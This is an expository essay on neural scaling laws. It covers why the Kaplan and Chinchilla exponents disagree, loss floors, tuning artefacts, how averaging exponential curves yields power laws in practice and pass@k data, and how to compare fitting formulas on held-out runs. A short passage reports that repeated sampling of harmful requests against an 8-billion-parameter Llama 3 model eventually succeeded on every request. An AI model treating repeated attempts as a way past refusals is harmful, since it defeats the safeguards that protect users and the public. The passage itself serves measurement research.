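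But the simulation is an extrapolation, because its smallest model has about 440,000 parameters in total, a hundredth of the smallest in Hoffmann's list. Pearce and Song partly filled this gap by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total on text from books. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a similar result for two-layer transformers trained on 100-token passages. Leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count gave an exponent of 0.742, while including them gave nearly equal growth rates for the best model size and the best amount of data.

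Not every miscount matters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's published parameter counts differ from those implied by a standard formula, by 7 percent on average and up to 15 percent. Refitting the law with either set of counts barely changed it. They then distorted the counts on purpose:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor c shifts the line sideways on a log-log plot. The fit absorbs the change into A, which becomes A·c^α, and leaves the exponent alone.
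- Adding the same number to every count changes small models far more than large ones, so it bends the line. Additions from about −40 million to +40 million moved the fitted α from 0.20 to 0.48. The smallest model had 42 million parameters.

When checking a scaling law, it helps to compute the share of the total left out of the count at both ends of the fitted range. If the share is the same, the omission doesn't change the exponent. In Kaplan's case, the share fell from over 99 percent to a few percent across the range.

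### Warmup, batch size and learning rate

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the same disagreement experimentally. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. They first imitated Kaplan's procedure, then corrected it one step at a time. The table below shows the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last drops the learning-rate decay.

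| Procedure | Exponent for model size | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent should be compared with 0.88, not 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.88 from runs that nearly all used the same batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two updates of its parameters. They knew that this batch size was too large for small models, and correcting for this lowered the exponent to 0.73.

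The first correction is to count the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's count left out both this layer and the embedding table. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no compute, but the final layer multiplies large matrices, which takes a significant amount. Leaving out the final layer omitted 94 percent of the parameters used in such multiplications for Porian's smallest model and 8 percent for the largest.

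The second concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. Small models reached the compute budget at which they would have been the best choice before the warmup ended. They needed extra text to get past it, which inflated the best amount of data at small budgets. As budgets increased, the best amount of data therefore grew more slowly, and the best model size appeared to grow faster. Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter.

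After warmup, most schedules lower the learning rate again. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that this decay explained their disagreement with Kaplan, because Kaplan's schedule was far longer than the relevant runs. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Pearce and Song also found little effect in their tiny models. When they chose the best learning rate for each model, the exponent was 0.49 both with a constant learning rate and with a separate decay for each training length. With one learning rate for all models, it was 0.58.

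The final correction was to tune the training settings for each model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the batch size rose from 20 passages to 640 and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. The exponent then matched Hoffmann's, even though these runs used no learning-rate decay.

The uncounted final layer had the largest effect, followed by the warmup, the lack of tuning and, far behind, the decay. The size of each effect could depend on the order of the corrections. Porian and colleagues partly checked this by keeping the tuned settings and undoing the first two corrections, which gave an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted value. The uncounted layer and the warmup together therefore raised the exponent by about 0.22, much the same as in the table.

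This does not fully agree with Pearce and Song, who get an exponent of 0.74 or more from counting alone. Their simulation has no warmup and includes far smaller models, for which the omitted share is larger. How much of the gap each cause explains thus depends on the range of model sizes. Every cause distorts the results most for small models. As models grow, the final layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the settings. A straight line fitted mainly to small models therefore distorts predictions for large ones.

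### The missing floor

Kaplan and Hoffmann also appear to disagree about how fast the loss falls. Kaplan reported that it falls as C^−0.057 at a fixed batch size, or C^−0.050 after the batch correction. In the Chinchilla form, the exponent for optimally split compute is γ = αβ/(α+β). This is 0.155 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.178 with the Epoch AI constants, about three times Kaplan's values.

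But the exponents describe different quantities. Kaplan's applies to the whole loss, and the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part above the floor. With optimally split compute,

L = E + A·C^−γ

where A is a new constant. Multiplying the derivative, −γ·A·C^(−γ−1), by C/L gives the slope on a log-log plot. Since A·C^−γ is L − E, the size of the local exponent is

γ·(L − E)/L

With E = 1.8 and γ = 0.178, close to the Epoch AI values, the local exponent is 0.178 × 1.2/3.0 = 0.071 at a loss of 3.0 and 0.178 × 0.4/2.2 = 0.032 at a loss of 2.2. It falls only because the floor, E, is a larger part of the loss at the second point, with no change in the model or the data.

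Suppose that someone measures the slope at a loss of 3.0 and extends it as a power law.

| Compute, relative to the starting point | Loss on the curve | Loss on the extended line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.56 |

After a tenfold increase in compute, the line is off by 0.05 nats, which a researcher could easily attribute to variation between runs. After a thousandfold increase, it is off by 0.32 nats. At about 1,300 times the starting compute, the line crosses the floor and predicts a loss that no model can reach.

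But leaving out the floor does not by itself explain Kaplan's exponent. The slope of this curve is 0.057 at a loss of about 2.65 and would be about 0.13 at losses near 7, where Kaplan's smallest models were. Results across such a wide range of models should have shown a visible bend, but Kaplan and colleagues saw an almost straight line.

Kaplan's compute count leaves out the embeddings, which helps to explain why. For a model with 10,000 parameters outside the embeddings, this count is about a hundredth of the total compute given by Pearce and Song's formula, so the model's point moves two orders of magnitude to the left on the plot. The points for large models hardly move. The shift stretches out the steep, small-scale end of the curve and makes it shallower, which cancels much of the bend caused by the floor.

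Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated data and got exponents of 0.069 and 0.066, not far from 0.057. This formula fitted better than one with a floor over Kaplan's range, but worse when they counted all the compute.

Porian and colleagues found a similar coincidence in real runs. The long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small models, while omitting the final layer understated their compute. These errors nearly cancelled on a plot of loss against compute, so the curve from the imitation of Kaplan's procedure lay almost on top of the fully corrected one. But the exponent for the best model size was 0.835 with the imitation and 0.497 with the corrected procedure. A loss curve can therefore look right even when the advice on model size drawn from the same runs is wrong.

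The floor also matters when model size alone varies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies count all parameters and always fit a floor. This removes a known error, but the floor is an extra quantity to estimate, and the runs may not determine it well. Porian's tuned runs, fitted with a floor, gave an exponent of about 0.1 for loss against compute, twice Kaplan's value but well below 0.155.

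### When a bend comes from bad tuning

Porian's untuned small models made a slope too steep. Untuned large models make a slope too shallow, so progress appears to slow down. In the table above, the loss falls from 2.60 to 2.33 between 10 and 100 times the starting compute, which is a slope of 0.047. If a poor learning rate raised the second loss by 0.1 nats, the measured slope would be 0.029. The properly tuned curve doesn't become that flat until 1,000 times the starting compute.

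This can happen without warning in the small runs. Luke Metz, then at Google Research, describes an example in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*. Metz trained simple image classifiers with three hidden layers, chose a learning rate using widths of 64 to 256, and kept it for larger models. The losses lay close to a straight line over more than two orders of magnitude in width, but a model a little over ten times wider did far worse than the line predicted.

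To find out why, Metz trained models of 12 widths at 12 learning rates each, with three random starts per combination, for 432 runs in all. Wider models needed smaller learning rates. With a suitable rate, the large model came close to the original prediction, so the bend had come from the training recipe. The best learning rate followed a power law in width, which could guide the choice for still larger models, but this would be another extrapolation. Metz points out that some other setting could fail at the next order of magnitude.

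*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports one such failure in a comparison of two versions of a training algorithm, which differ in how long the sizes of past gradients affect the updates. The two performed about equally well on small language models, but on a larger one, the version that kept this period constant became unstable and diverged.

Researchers can't repeat Metz's sweep for the largest language models because each run takes too much compute. A common alternative is to choose rules for initial values and learning rates that keep the best learning rate roughly the same as the model widens. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) studies why the most prominent of these schemes, μP, works. It compares 16 variants and traces the benefit mainly to a much larger learning rate for the embedding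 layer. When this rate is too small, training becomes unstable. The warmup also has to be right for the best learning rate to carry over to wider models.

These choices may affect the exponent as well as the quality of individual runs. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, small transformers had a mean exponent for model size of about 0.5 with μP and 0.35 with the standard scheme. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and passage length. Still, a published exponent describes models of every size trained with a particular recipe, and a different recipe may give a different exponent.

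Porian and colleagues tuned their small models directly and fitted power laws to the best batch size and learning rate. The sweep used about a third more compute than one of their scaling experiments with a constant learning rate. They later calculated that models of up to 57 million parameters would have sufficed, using less than a tenth of that compute. They also checked the settings on their largest model, which had 901 million parameters. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend they had fitted to smaller compute budgets. Power laws with a floor extrapolated poorly in their less well-tuned experiments.

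From this they suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of good tuning. Metz similarly suggests that when a large model falls short of the power law, researchers should suspect the setup first, a rule OpenAI reportedly follows often. This is a sensible way to find mistakes. Metz's large model would have looked like evidence of a limit if nobody had tried a smaller learning rate.

The rule is circular as a test of the power law, though. If researchers accept runs that lie on the line and keep adjusting those that fall short, they will end up supporting the power law whether or not it is true. Some bends are real, and tuning should not remove them. Porian's well-tuned loss curve still bends on a log-log plot because the unpredictability of text puts a floor under the loss. Someone who insisted on a straight line would keep searching for a better learning rate to remove that bend.

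A fairer test puts the same tuning effort into runs on both sides of the bend. At each of several sizes, researchers try a range of learning rates wide enough that the loss gets worse at both ends, then compare the best losses. If the bend disappears, bad tuning caused it. If it remains, the learning rate is no longer a plausible explanation, although batch size, warmup or another setting might be. It helps to decide in advance how much tuning to do, since there is always another setting to try.

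By this standard, the downward bend in Hoffmann's own plot of best model size against compute is still unexplained. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate decay to each run, but relied on earlier work and rules of thumb for most other settings. In the runs behind their frontier, the maximum learning rate fell from 2 × 10^−4 for the smallest models to 1.25 × 10^−4 for the largest. If these rates suited the largest models less well than the smaller ones, the largest models would have performed worse than they could have, and that alone would have bent the curve downwards. If the rates suited all the models equally well, the bend is real and the exponent of 0.50 also holds only locally.

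## Looking at the separate curves behind an average

Nearly every scaling curve is an average. A test loss averages over thousands of tokens, and a success rate averages over the problems in a benchmark. Even when the runs are well tuned and the slope is constant, the average may follow a power law that none of its parts follows. How far the power law holds then depends on the mix of parts. Psychologists encountered this problem when studying human learning, long before large language models existed.

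### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task with practice, with large gains early and small ones later. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a general law for this. The time a person takes on trial number P is

T = c + a·P^−b

where c is the floor, the time that no amount of practice can reduce. The main rival is an exponential, T = c + a·e^(−r(P−1)). Under the exponential, every trial removes the same fraction of the excess time, the part above the floor. Under the power law, that fraction is about b/P, so learning slows down as practice goes on.

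Averaging can make learning seem to slow down when it doesn't. Suppose two learners start with the same excess time, and one halves it every 5 trials while the other halves it every 50. Each learner's excess falls by a constant percentage per trial, but their average excess falls by about 7 percent per trial at the start and by only 1.4 percent after 50 trials, because by then the slow learner accounts for nearly all of it.

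The same thing happens with any number of exponential learners. At each moment, the average's relative rate of decline is the mean of the learners' individual rates, weighted by how much excess each still has. The fast learners lose their excess sooner, so the weight shifts to the slow ones. The weighted mean therefore falls, at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the same weights, and stays constant only if all the learners are equally fast. If the rates have a gamma distribution, which is either single-peaked or steadily falling, the average after t trials is exactly (1 + t/s)^−m, where s and m are constants. For t much larger than s, this is a power law with exponent m, even though each learner's curve is exponential.

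In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested whether this had happened in the data behind the law of practice. They fitted both formulas to 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in all the unaveraged data sets, but averaging favoured the power law. Heathcote and Mewhort had earlier pointed out that most power-law fits left out the floor, an omission that also affected Kaplan's exponents.

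One defence of the power law is that people often change strategy partway through practice, for example from working out a sum to remembering the answer. One person's curve then mixes two strategies, and a power law might still hold within each. A single learner may also combine processes that run at different speeds, so looking at each learner's curve separately may not separate those processes.

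All three researchers from the 2000 study contributed to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), which still attributes the power law to averaging. The simple exponential was a better description than the power law, but the paper found a fault in both. They assume that improvement is fastest at the start, whereas some learners clearly improve slowly at first. In a clear majority of the types of experiment it covers, the paper supports a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start.

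### Repeated attempts at a problem

Language models provide a cleaner example, because the curve for each part follows from elementary probability. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem in a benchmark up to 10,000 times. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, also called pass@k for k attempts. For Pythia-160M, a very small language model, coverage on a set of mathematics problems rose from 0.27 percent with one attempt to 57 percent with 10,000.

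For most models and tasks, −ln(coverage) fell roughly as a power of k. When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share follows the same power law. Brown and colleagues said the fits were less exact than those for training, and that some curves, such as the one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on formal mathematics, departed from them.

A power law is surprising here because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each problem separately, using data for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for commercial models on 159 harmful requests. On every problem, −ln(success) fell exponentially, while the average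 usually followed a power law.

The explanation lies in how p varies between problems. Let f(p) be the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p. The average failure rate is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. After many attempts, the only problems likely to remain unsolved are those with p below roughly 1/k, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the result in two steps. Substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^−z for large k. The powers of k then come out of the integral, leaving

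F(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^−b

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The exponent therefore measures how common very hard problems are. If b is 1, they are as common as other problems. If b is smaller, they pile up near zero and the average falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law at large k, then f must have a power-law tail near zero.

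### Where the line ends

Suppose that success rates are uniform between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1) and approaches a power law with exponent 1. If the rates are instead uniform between 0.01 and 1, so that every problem has at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, the average failure rate becomes 0.99^k/(k + 1), and its local exponent is k/(k + 1) + 0.01005·k.

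| Attempts per problem | Failure rate, rates from 0 to 1 | Local exponent | Failure rate, rates from 0.01 to 1 | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.082 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.0036 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 1.00 | 0.00000004 | 11.05 |

The first ten attempts don't reveal the cut-off. At k = 10, the curve with the cut-off has a local exponent closer to 1 than that of the curve that approaches a power law. Extending it from there with an exponent of 1 would give a predicted failure rate of 0.0008 after 1,000 attempts, about 19,000 times too high. The bend appears only as k approaches one divided by the lowest success rate. If the lowest rate were one in a million, the line would stay nearly straight until about 100,000 attempts.

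This seems to have happened in the data on harmful requests. Attacks on one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, succeeded faster than any power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the change in the average.

If some problems are impossible, the curve bends the other way and levels off. In Brown and colleagues' data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model never reached full coverage on a set of 128 school mathematics problems, because the answer key had an error. One such problem keeps the failure rate from falling below about 0.8 percent, however many attempts the model makes.

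On any finite benchmark, the power law must end, because one problem is the hardest. If the success rates have a power-law tail with exponent b all the way to zero, the lowest rate among m problems is typically around m^(−1/b). For 128 problems, that is about 1/128 when b is 1, but about 1/16,000 when b is 0.5. Once the number of attempts is far above the reciprocal of this rate, the hardest problem accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average failure rate falls exponentially. A power law with a shallow slope can therefore last far longer than a steep one on the same benchmark.

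The tail can also contain more than one power law. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a large term with a steep slope can hide a small term with a shallow one. For example, if the failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.005/k^0.25, its local exponent is 0.96 at k = 10 and 0.32 at k = 10,000. Extending the slope at k = 10 would predict a failure rate at k = 10,000 that is about an eighth of the true one.

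They give two further reasons to distrust a straight line fitted to pass@k. The points for different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and some points are much noisier than others. They fit a distribution of difficulty to the number of successes on each problem, then calculate the average curve from it instead of fitting that curve directly. They also make more attempts at the problems that look hardest. With 10,000 attempts in total, this method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem at least as well as the alternatives in every comparison. An earlier version by Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponents of synthetic power laws with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fit.

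These methods still depend on an assumption about problems too hard to measure. Kazdan and colleagues use a beta distribution, which always has a power-law tail near zero, so their forecast must turn into a power law at large k. A beta distribution cannot represent a cut-off at 0.01. More attempts on the hardest problems would help, but only for the benchmark being tested. If rates were truly uniform from 0 to 1, a sample of 128 problems would still have a 28 percent chance of containing none below 0.01. Even knowing all 128 rates exactly would therefore not settle whether the same source includes harder problems.

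### Skills learned in steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to training. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills help with many more predictions than others. If the k-th most useful skill matters for a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and networks learn the most useful skills first, then the loss above the floor falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills learned. This is the earlier result about the combined frequency of rare items, and the curve is smooth even though the network learns each skill in one step.

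To relate skills to model size, they assume that every skill needs the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned, n, is then proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, they assume that the network must see a fixed number of relevant examples before it learns a skill. The n-th skill then needs an amount of data proportional to n^(α+1), which gives a smaller exponent, α/(α+1). They expect the same exponent for training steps.

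They first built a task where these assumptions should hold. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was even or odd. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can produce a power law, but the researchers had built the power law it requires into the data.

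For language, the evidence was weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The mean loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest was off the trend, and they left it out of the fit. The loss on some individual tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This is consistent with their theoretical model if most tokens depend on many skills, but then a gradual curve is no longer evidence against it. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could have been noise.

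They then tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly they affected the smallest model's parameters. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this agreement is only a rough check.

The quantization model's predicted link between exponents is a sharper test. Under that link, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies one of 0.071 for data, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training steps, which makes the exponents for steps and parameters equal. The paper does not present this as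 a full account of scaling either. Several learning processes can produce a smooth total, and telling them apart takes more than one kind of measurement.

As with repeated attempts, a power law in the quantization model lasts only as long as the supply of rare skills. If the exponent is small, the end of the list of skills affects the curve long before the network reaches it. If α were 0.083 and the list stopped at a million skills, the local exponent of the loss above the floor would already be 0.19 once the network had learned the first thousand, so the loss would be falling faster than the power law predicts.

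### Following single tokens through training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. In more than 110 training runs, they recorded the loss on individual tokens from a fixed validation set. For each token, they fitted an S-shaped curve that falls from a high plateau to a lower one. The midpoint of the drop is the token's learning time.

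They then asked whether the shape of the total loss curve depends on how each token's loss drops or on when it drops. They lined up all the drops at their midpoints and averaged them into one standard shape. Then they replaced each token's drop with this shape, kept the measured learning times, and added up the curves. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the result closely matched the measured rate at which the total loss fell. The learning times followed an approximate power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

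The same procedure also worked across runs that varied the amount of data or the size of the model. But the fitted ranges were short: the data ranged from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and the compute per token varied by a factor of 12. Many smooth curves resemble a power law over a twelvefold range, so these results are better evidence for the account of how the parts add up than for a power law in the total that continues beyond the fitted range.

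Wang and colleagues also compared three runs with different random seeds and found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times. This partly addresses the concern about noise in the earlier Pythia curves, although it concerns training time rather than model size. It does not settle whether learning is stepwise, because the researchers fitted a single S-curve to each token as a simple way to extract its main drop. A token that improved in several stages would also have received a single midpoint. The reconstruction also does not explain why the learning times follow a power law. That question is about the data and the order of learning rather than the loss curve, and theories that derive exponents from the statistics of text try to answer it.

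Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence that the mix matters by changing it during training. They used a smaller model to identify training samples with many tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they gave these samples more weight from step 2,000 on, the validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mix. A slope measured on one mix of data therefore may not hold for another, even with the same model.

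### When an average is safe to use

One way to check an average is to plot the separate curves behind it twice, first on log-log axes, where a power law is straight, and then with only the vertical axis logarithmic, where an exponential is straight. Any known floor must be subtracted first. If there are too many curves to plot, they can be grouped by how fast they improve. The grouping should use different attempts from the plotting, because otherwise some problems that looked hard only through bad luck will appear to improve.

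Comparing the average with a typical curve is quicker still. If success rates are uniform between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after ten attempts is 9 percent, but the median problem, with a success rate of 0.5, has a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A gap this large means a few hard problems dominate the average. The geometric mean is also useful, because the geometric mean of exponentials is exponential. In the same example, it is e^−k after k attempts, even though the ordinary average is close to a power law.

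The average is still the right quantity for a developer who wants to know what share of a large, stable stream of problems a model will solve in k attempts, even though no single problem follows the average curve. The power law can be extended to k attempts as long as the new problems come from the same mix and its tail of hard problems continues down to success rates of about 1/k per attempt.

The average is a poor guide to any particular problem, though. Someone worried about one dangerous request needs that request's own success rate, because the chance that every attempt at it fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Sometimes the average also describes a gain that users can't get in practice. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent.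 But a user without an answer key has to pick one of the answers, and the common methods for doing that improved the success rate at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

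## Comparing the power law with other formulas on held-out runs

A drifting slope is a reason to doubt a power law, but it doesn't show which formula would be better. Many formulas produce curves that bend, and several will usually fit the same measurements closely. One way to choose is to fit each formula to the smaller runs and see how well it predicts the largest ones.

### How to run the comparison

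1. Before looking at the largest runs, write down the candidate formulas, the fitting method and the score.
2. Hold out the largest runs. A random selection would mostly test interpolation.
3. Fit every candidate to the remaining runs in the same way. If a formula has a setting to choose, such as its number of bends, choose it by predicting the largest of these remaining runs.
4. Predict the held-out runs, score the predictions and compare the errors with the variation between random seeds.

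A common score is the root mean squared log error, √(mean of (ln ŷ − ln y)²), where ŷ is the prediction and y the measurement. A score of 0.01 means a typical error of about one percent. Scoring the whole loss L is safer than scoring only the part above the floor E. As *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out, a straight-line fit to L − E needs an extremely accurate estimate of E, especially at large scale. If the true excess is 0.1 nats and the estimated floor is off by 0.02 nats, the estimated excess is off by 20 percent.

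Small percentage differences in loss can matter, though. When the local exponent of loss against compute is 0.05, reducing loss by one percent takes about 22 percent more compute.

Comparing formulas on the runs used to fit them favours complicated ones. If one formula contains another as a special case, it always fits those runs at least as well, even when its extra constants only follow noise. Those constants can make predictions worse on held-out runs outside the fitted range. The differences between formulas are also larger there, because the error from an unmodelled bend grows with the square of the distance from the fitted range.

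The straight line fitted earlier to five points on the Chinchilla curve came within 0.6 percent of each point. At 6.3 billion parameters, twice the largest size in the fit, the line is 2 percent too low, and at 32 billion it is 7 percent too low.

Suppose each measured loss has one percent noise. The gap between prediction and measurement has a standard error of about 1.5 percent at 6.3 billion parameters and 2.2 percent at 32 billion, because noise in the fitted slope affects predictions more at larger sizes. One held-out model at twice the largest fitted size would probably not show that the line predicts poorly, but one at ten times that size would. Predicting best at twice the largest fitted size is therefore fairly weak evidence for a formula.

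### The candidate formulas

The simplest candidates are the pure power law, y = A·x^−α, and the power law with a floor, y = E + A·x^−α. The second can represent a slope that shrinks but not one that grows.

Some curves start out flat because the smallest models do no better than guessing. To allow for this, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed a formula they call M4:

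(y − E) / (y₀ − y)^q = A·x^−α

Here y₀ is the error from random guessing, and q is zero or more. If q is zero, the denominator is 1 and M4 reduces to the power law with a floor. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the local exponent of the part above the floor:

α / (1 + q·(y − E)/(y₀ − y))

Near the guessing level, y₀ − y is tiny, so for positive q this exponent is close to zero. The exponent approaches α as y approaches the floor. M4 can therefore represent a curve that steepens and then flattens, but not one that gets worse before it improves.

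For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to relate a model's pass rate R to training compute C:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches the ceiling R_max, with half of the gain achieved at C_mid. The exponent B sets how steep the rise is. Rearranging gives

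(R_max − R) / (R − R₀) = (C_mid/C)^B

This sigmoid is M4 with q = 1, applied to the failure rate 1 − R. When C is far above C_mid, the gap R_max − R falls as C^−B, so the sigmoid approaches a power law with a ceiling.

The most flexible candidate is the broken power law that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*:

y = E + A·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

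The product has one factor for each break. Break i lies at scale dᵢ and changes the exponent by cᵢ, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. Writing sᵢ for (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ), the local exponent of the part above the floor is

c₀ + Σ cᵢ·sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ)

Half of the change has happened by x = dᵢ. The middle 80 percent happens as scale grows by a factor of 81^fᵢ, which is 81 if fᵢ is 1 but only about 1.6 if fᵢ is 0.1. If the sum becomes negative, the curve rises, so two breaks can describe double descent.

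| Formula | Constants to fit | Shapes it can represent on a log-log plot |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | Straight line |
| Power law with floor | 3 | Steady flattening |
| Sigmoid, for the failure rate | 3, with R₀ known | Flat, then steeper, then flat |
| M4 | 4, with y₀ known | Steady flattening, or flat, then steeper, then flat |
| Broken power law with n breaks | 3 + 3n | Steeper or shallower at each break, including rises |

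### Tests on image and language tasks

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues begin with an image classifier trained on increasing numbers of examples. Its error on a separate test looked like a straight line on a log-log plot. They fitted the power law with a floor to results from up to 500 million examples, trying several exponents and refitting the other constants for each. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave nearly the same curve over the fitted range.

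The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error at one to two billion examples. With ten times as much data, 58 percent of the error above the floor remains under the first exponent and 40 percent under the second. This comparison covers only one classifier, and the researchers found 0.40 by looking at the held-out results, so 0.40 isn't a successful forecast. But the comparison does show that a close fit can leave the exponent very uncertain.

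They then compared formulas on about 90 learning curves, 72 from image classification and the rest from translation, language modelling and other language tasks. They fitted each formula to the lower half of the range of training examples and tested it on the upper half. Besides M4 and the power law with and without a floor, they included M3, y = A·(1/x + g)^α, which also flattens at large x.

M4 gave the best predictions on more than 70 percent of the image tasks. For the five language models, adding the floor to the pure power law cut the prediction error by a factor of about 9 to 25, while going further to M4 made little difference. That would make sense if the language models were already past the guessing stage. On ten noisier curves from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tests, M3 did as well as M4.

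An artificial example shows what the extra constant in M4 is for. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labels that were wrong 20 percent of the time, so the error floor was known to be 0.2. The error was close to that of random guessing at first, then dropped quickly, and only later followed a power law above the floor. The power law with a floor extrapolated well only when they fitted it to data from the last stage, whereas M4 extrapolated well even when they included the earlier data.

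Caballero and colleagues tested the broken power law on the same collection. In the final version of their paper, it had the lowest prediction error on 69 percent of the 72 image tasks, compared with 14 percent for M4, and on 75 percent of the 20 language tasks. On one task, classifying ImageNet photographs from ten examples per class, its error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for M4 and 0.127 for the pure power law.

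But a count of wins doesn't show how large the losses were. Six of the image tasks combined the Caltech101 dataset with a type of network called an MLP mixer. The pure power law beat the broken one on five of these, in one case with an error of 0.083 against 0.193. Over all 72 image tasks, the published errors average about 0.032 for the broken power law and 0.042 for M4. The broken power law still does better, but by much less than 69 percent against 14 suggests.

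The result also depends on how one fits the formula. In a separate comparison on the same image tasks, Lee and colleagues' *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports average errors of 0.041 for the broken power law and 0.042 for M4, practically a tie. A formula with many constants can have many nearly equivalent fits, and a search may end at a poor one. Caballero and colleagues used a grid search to find a starting point before adjusting the constants.

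### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they wanted to tell from short runs which training recipes would still be improving in long ones. A recipe that brings fast gains early can level off at a low pass rate. In their experiments, for example, larger batches slowed learning at first but led to higher pass rates later.

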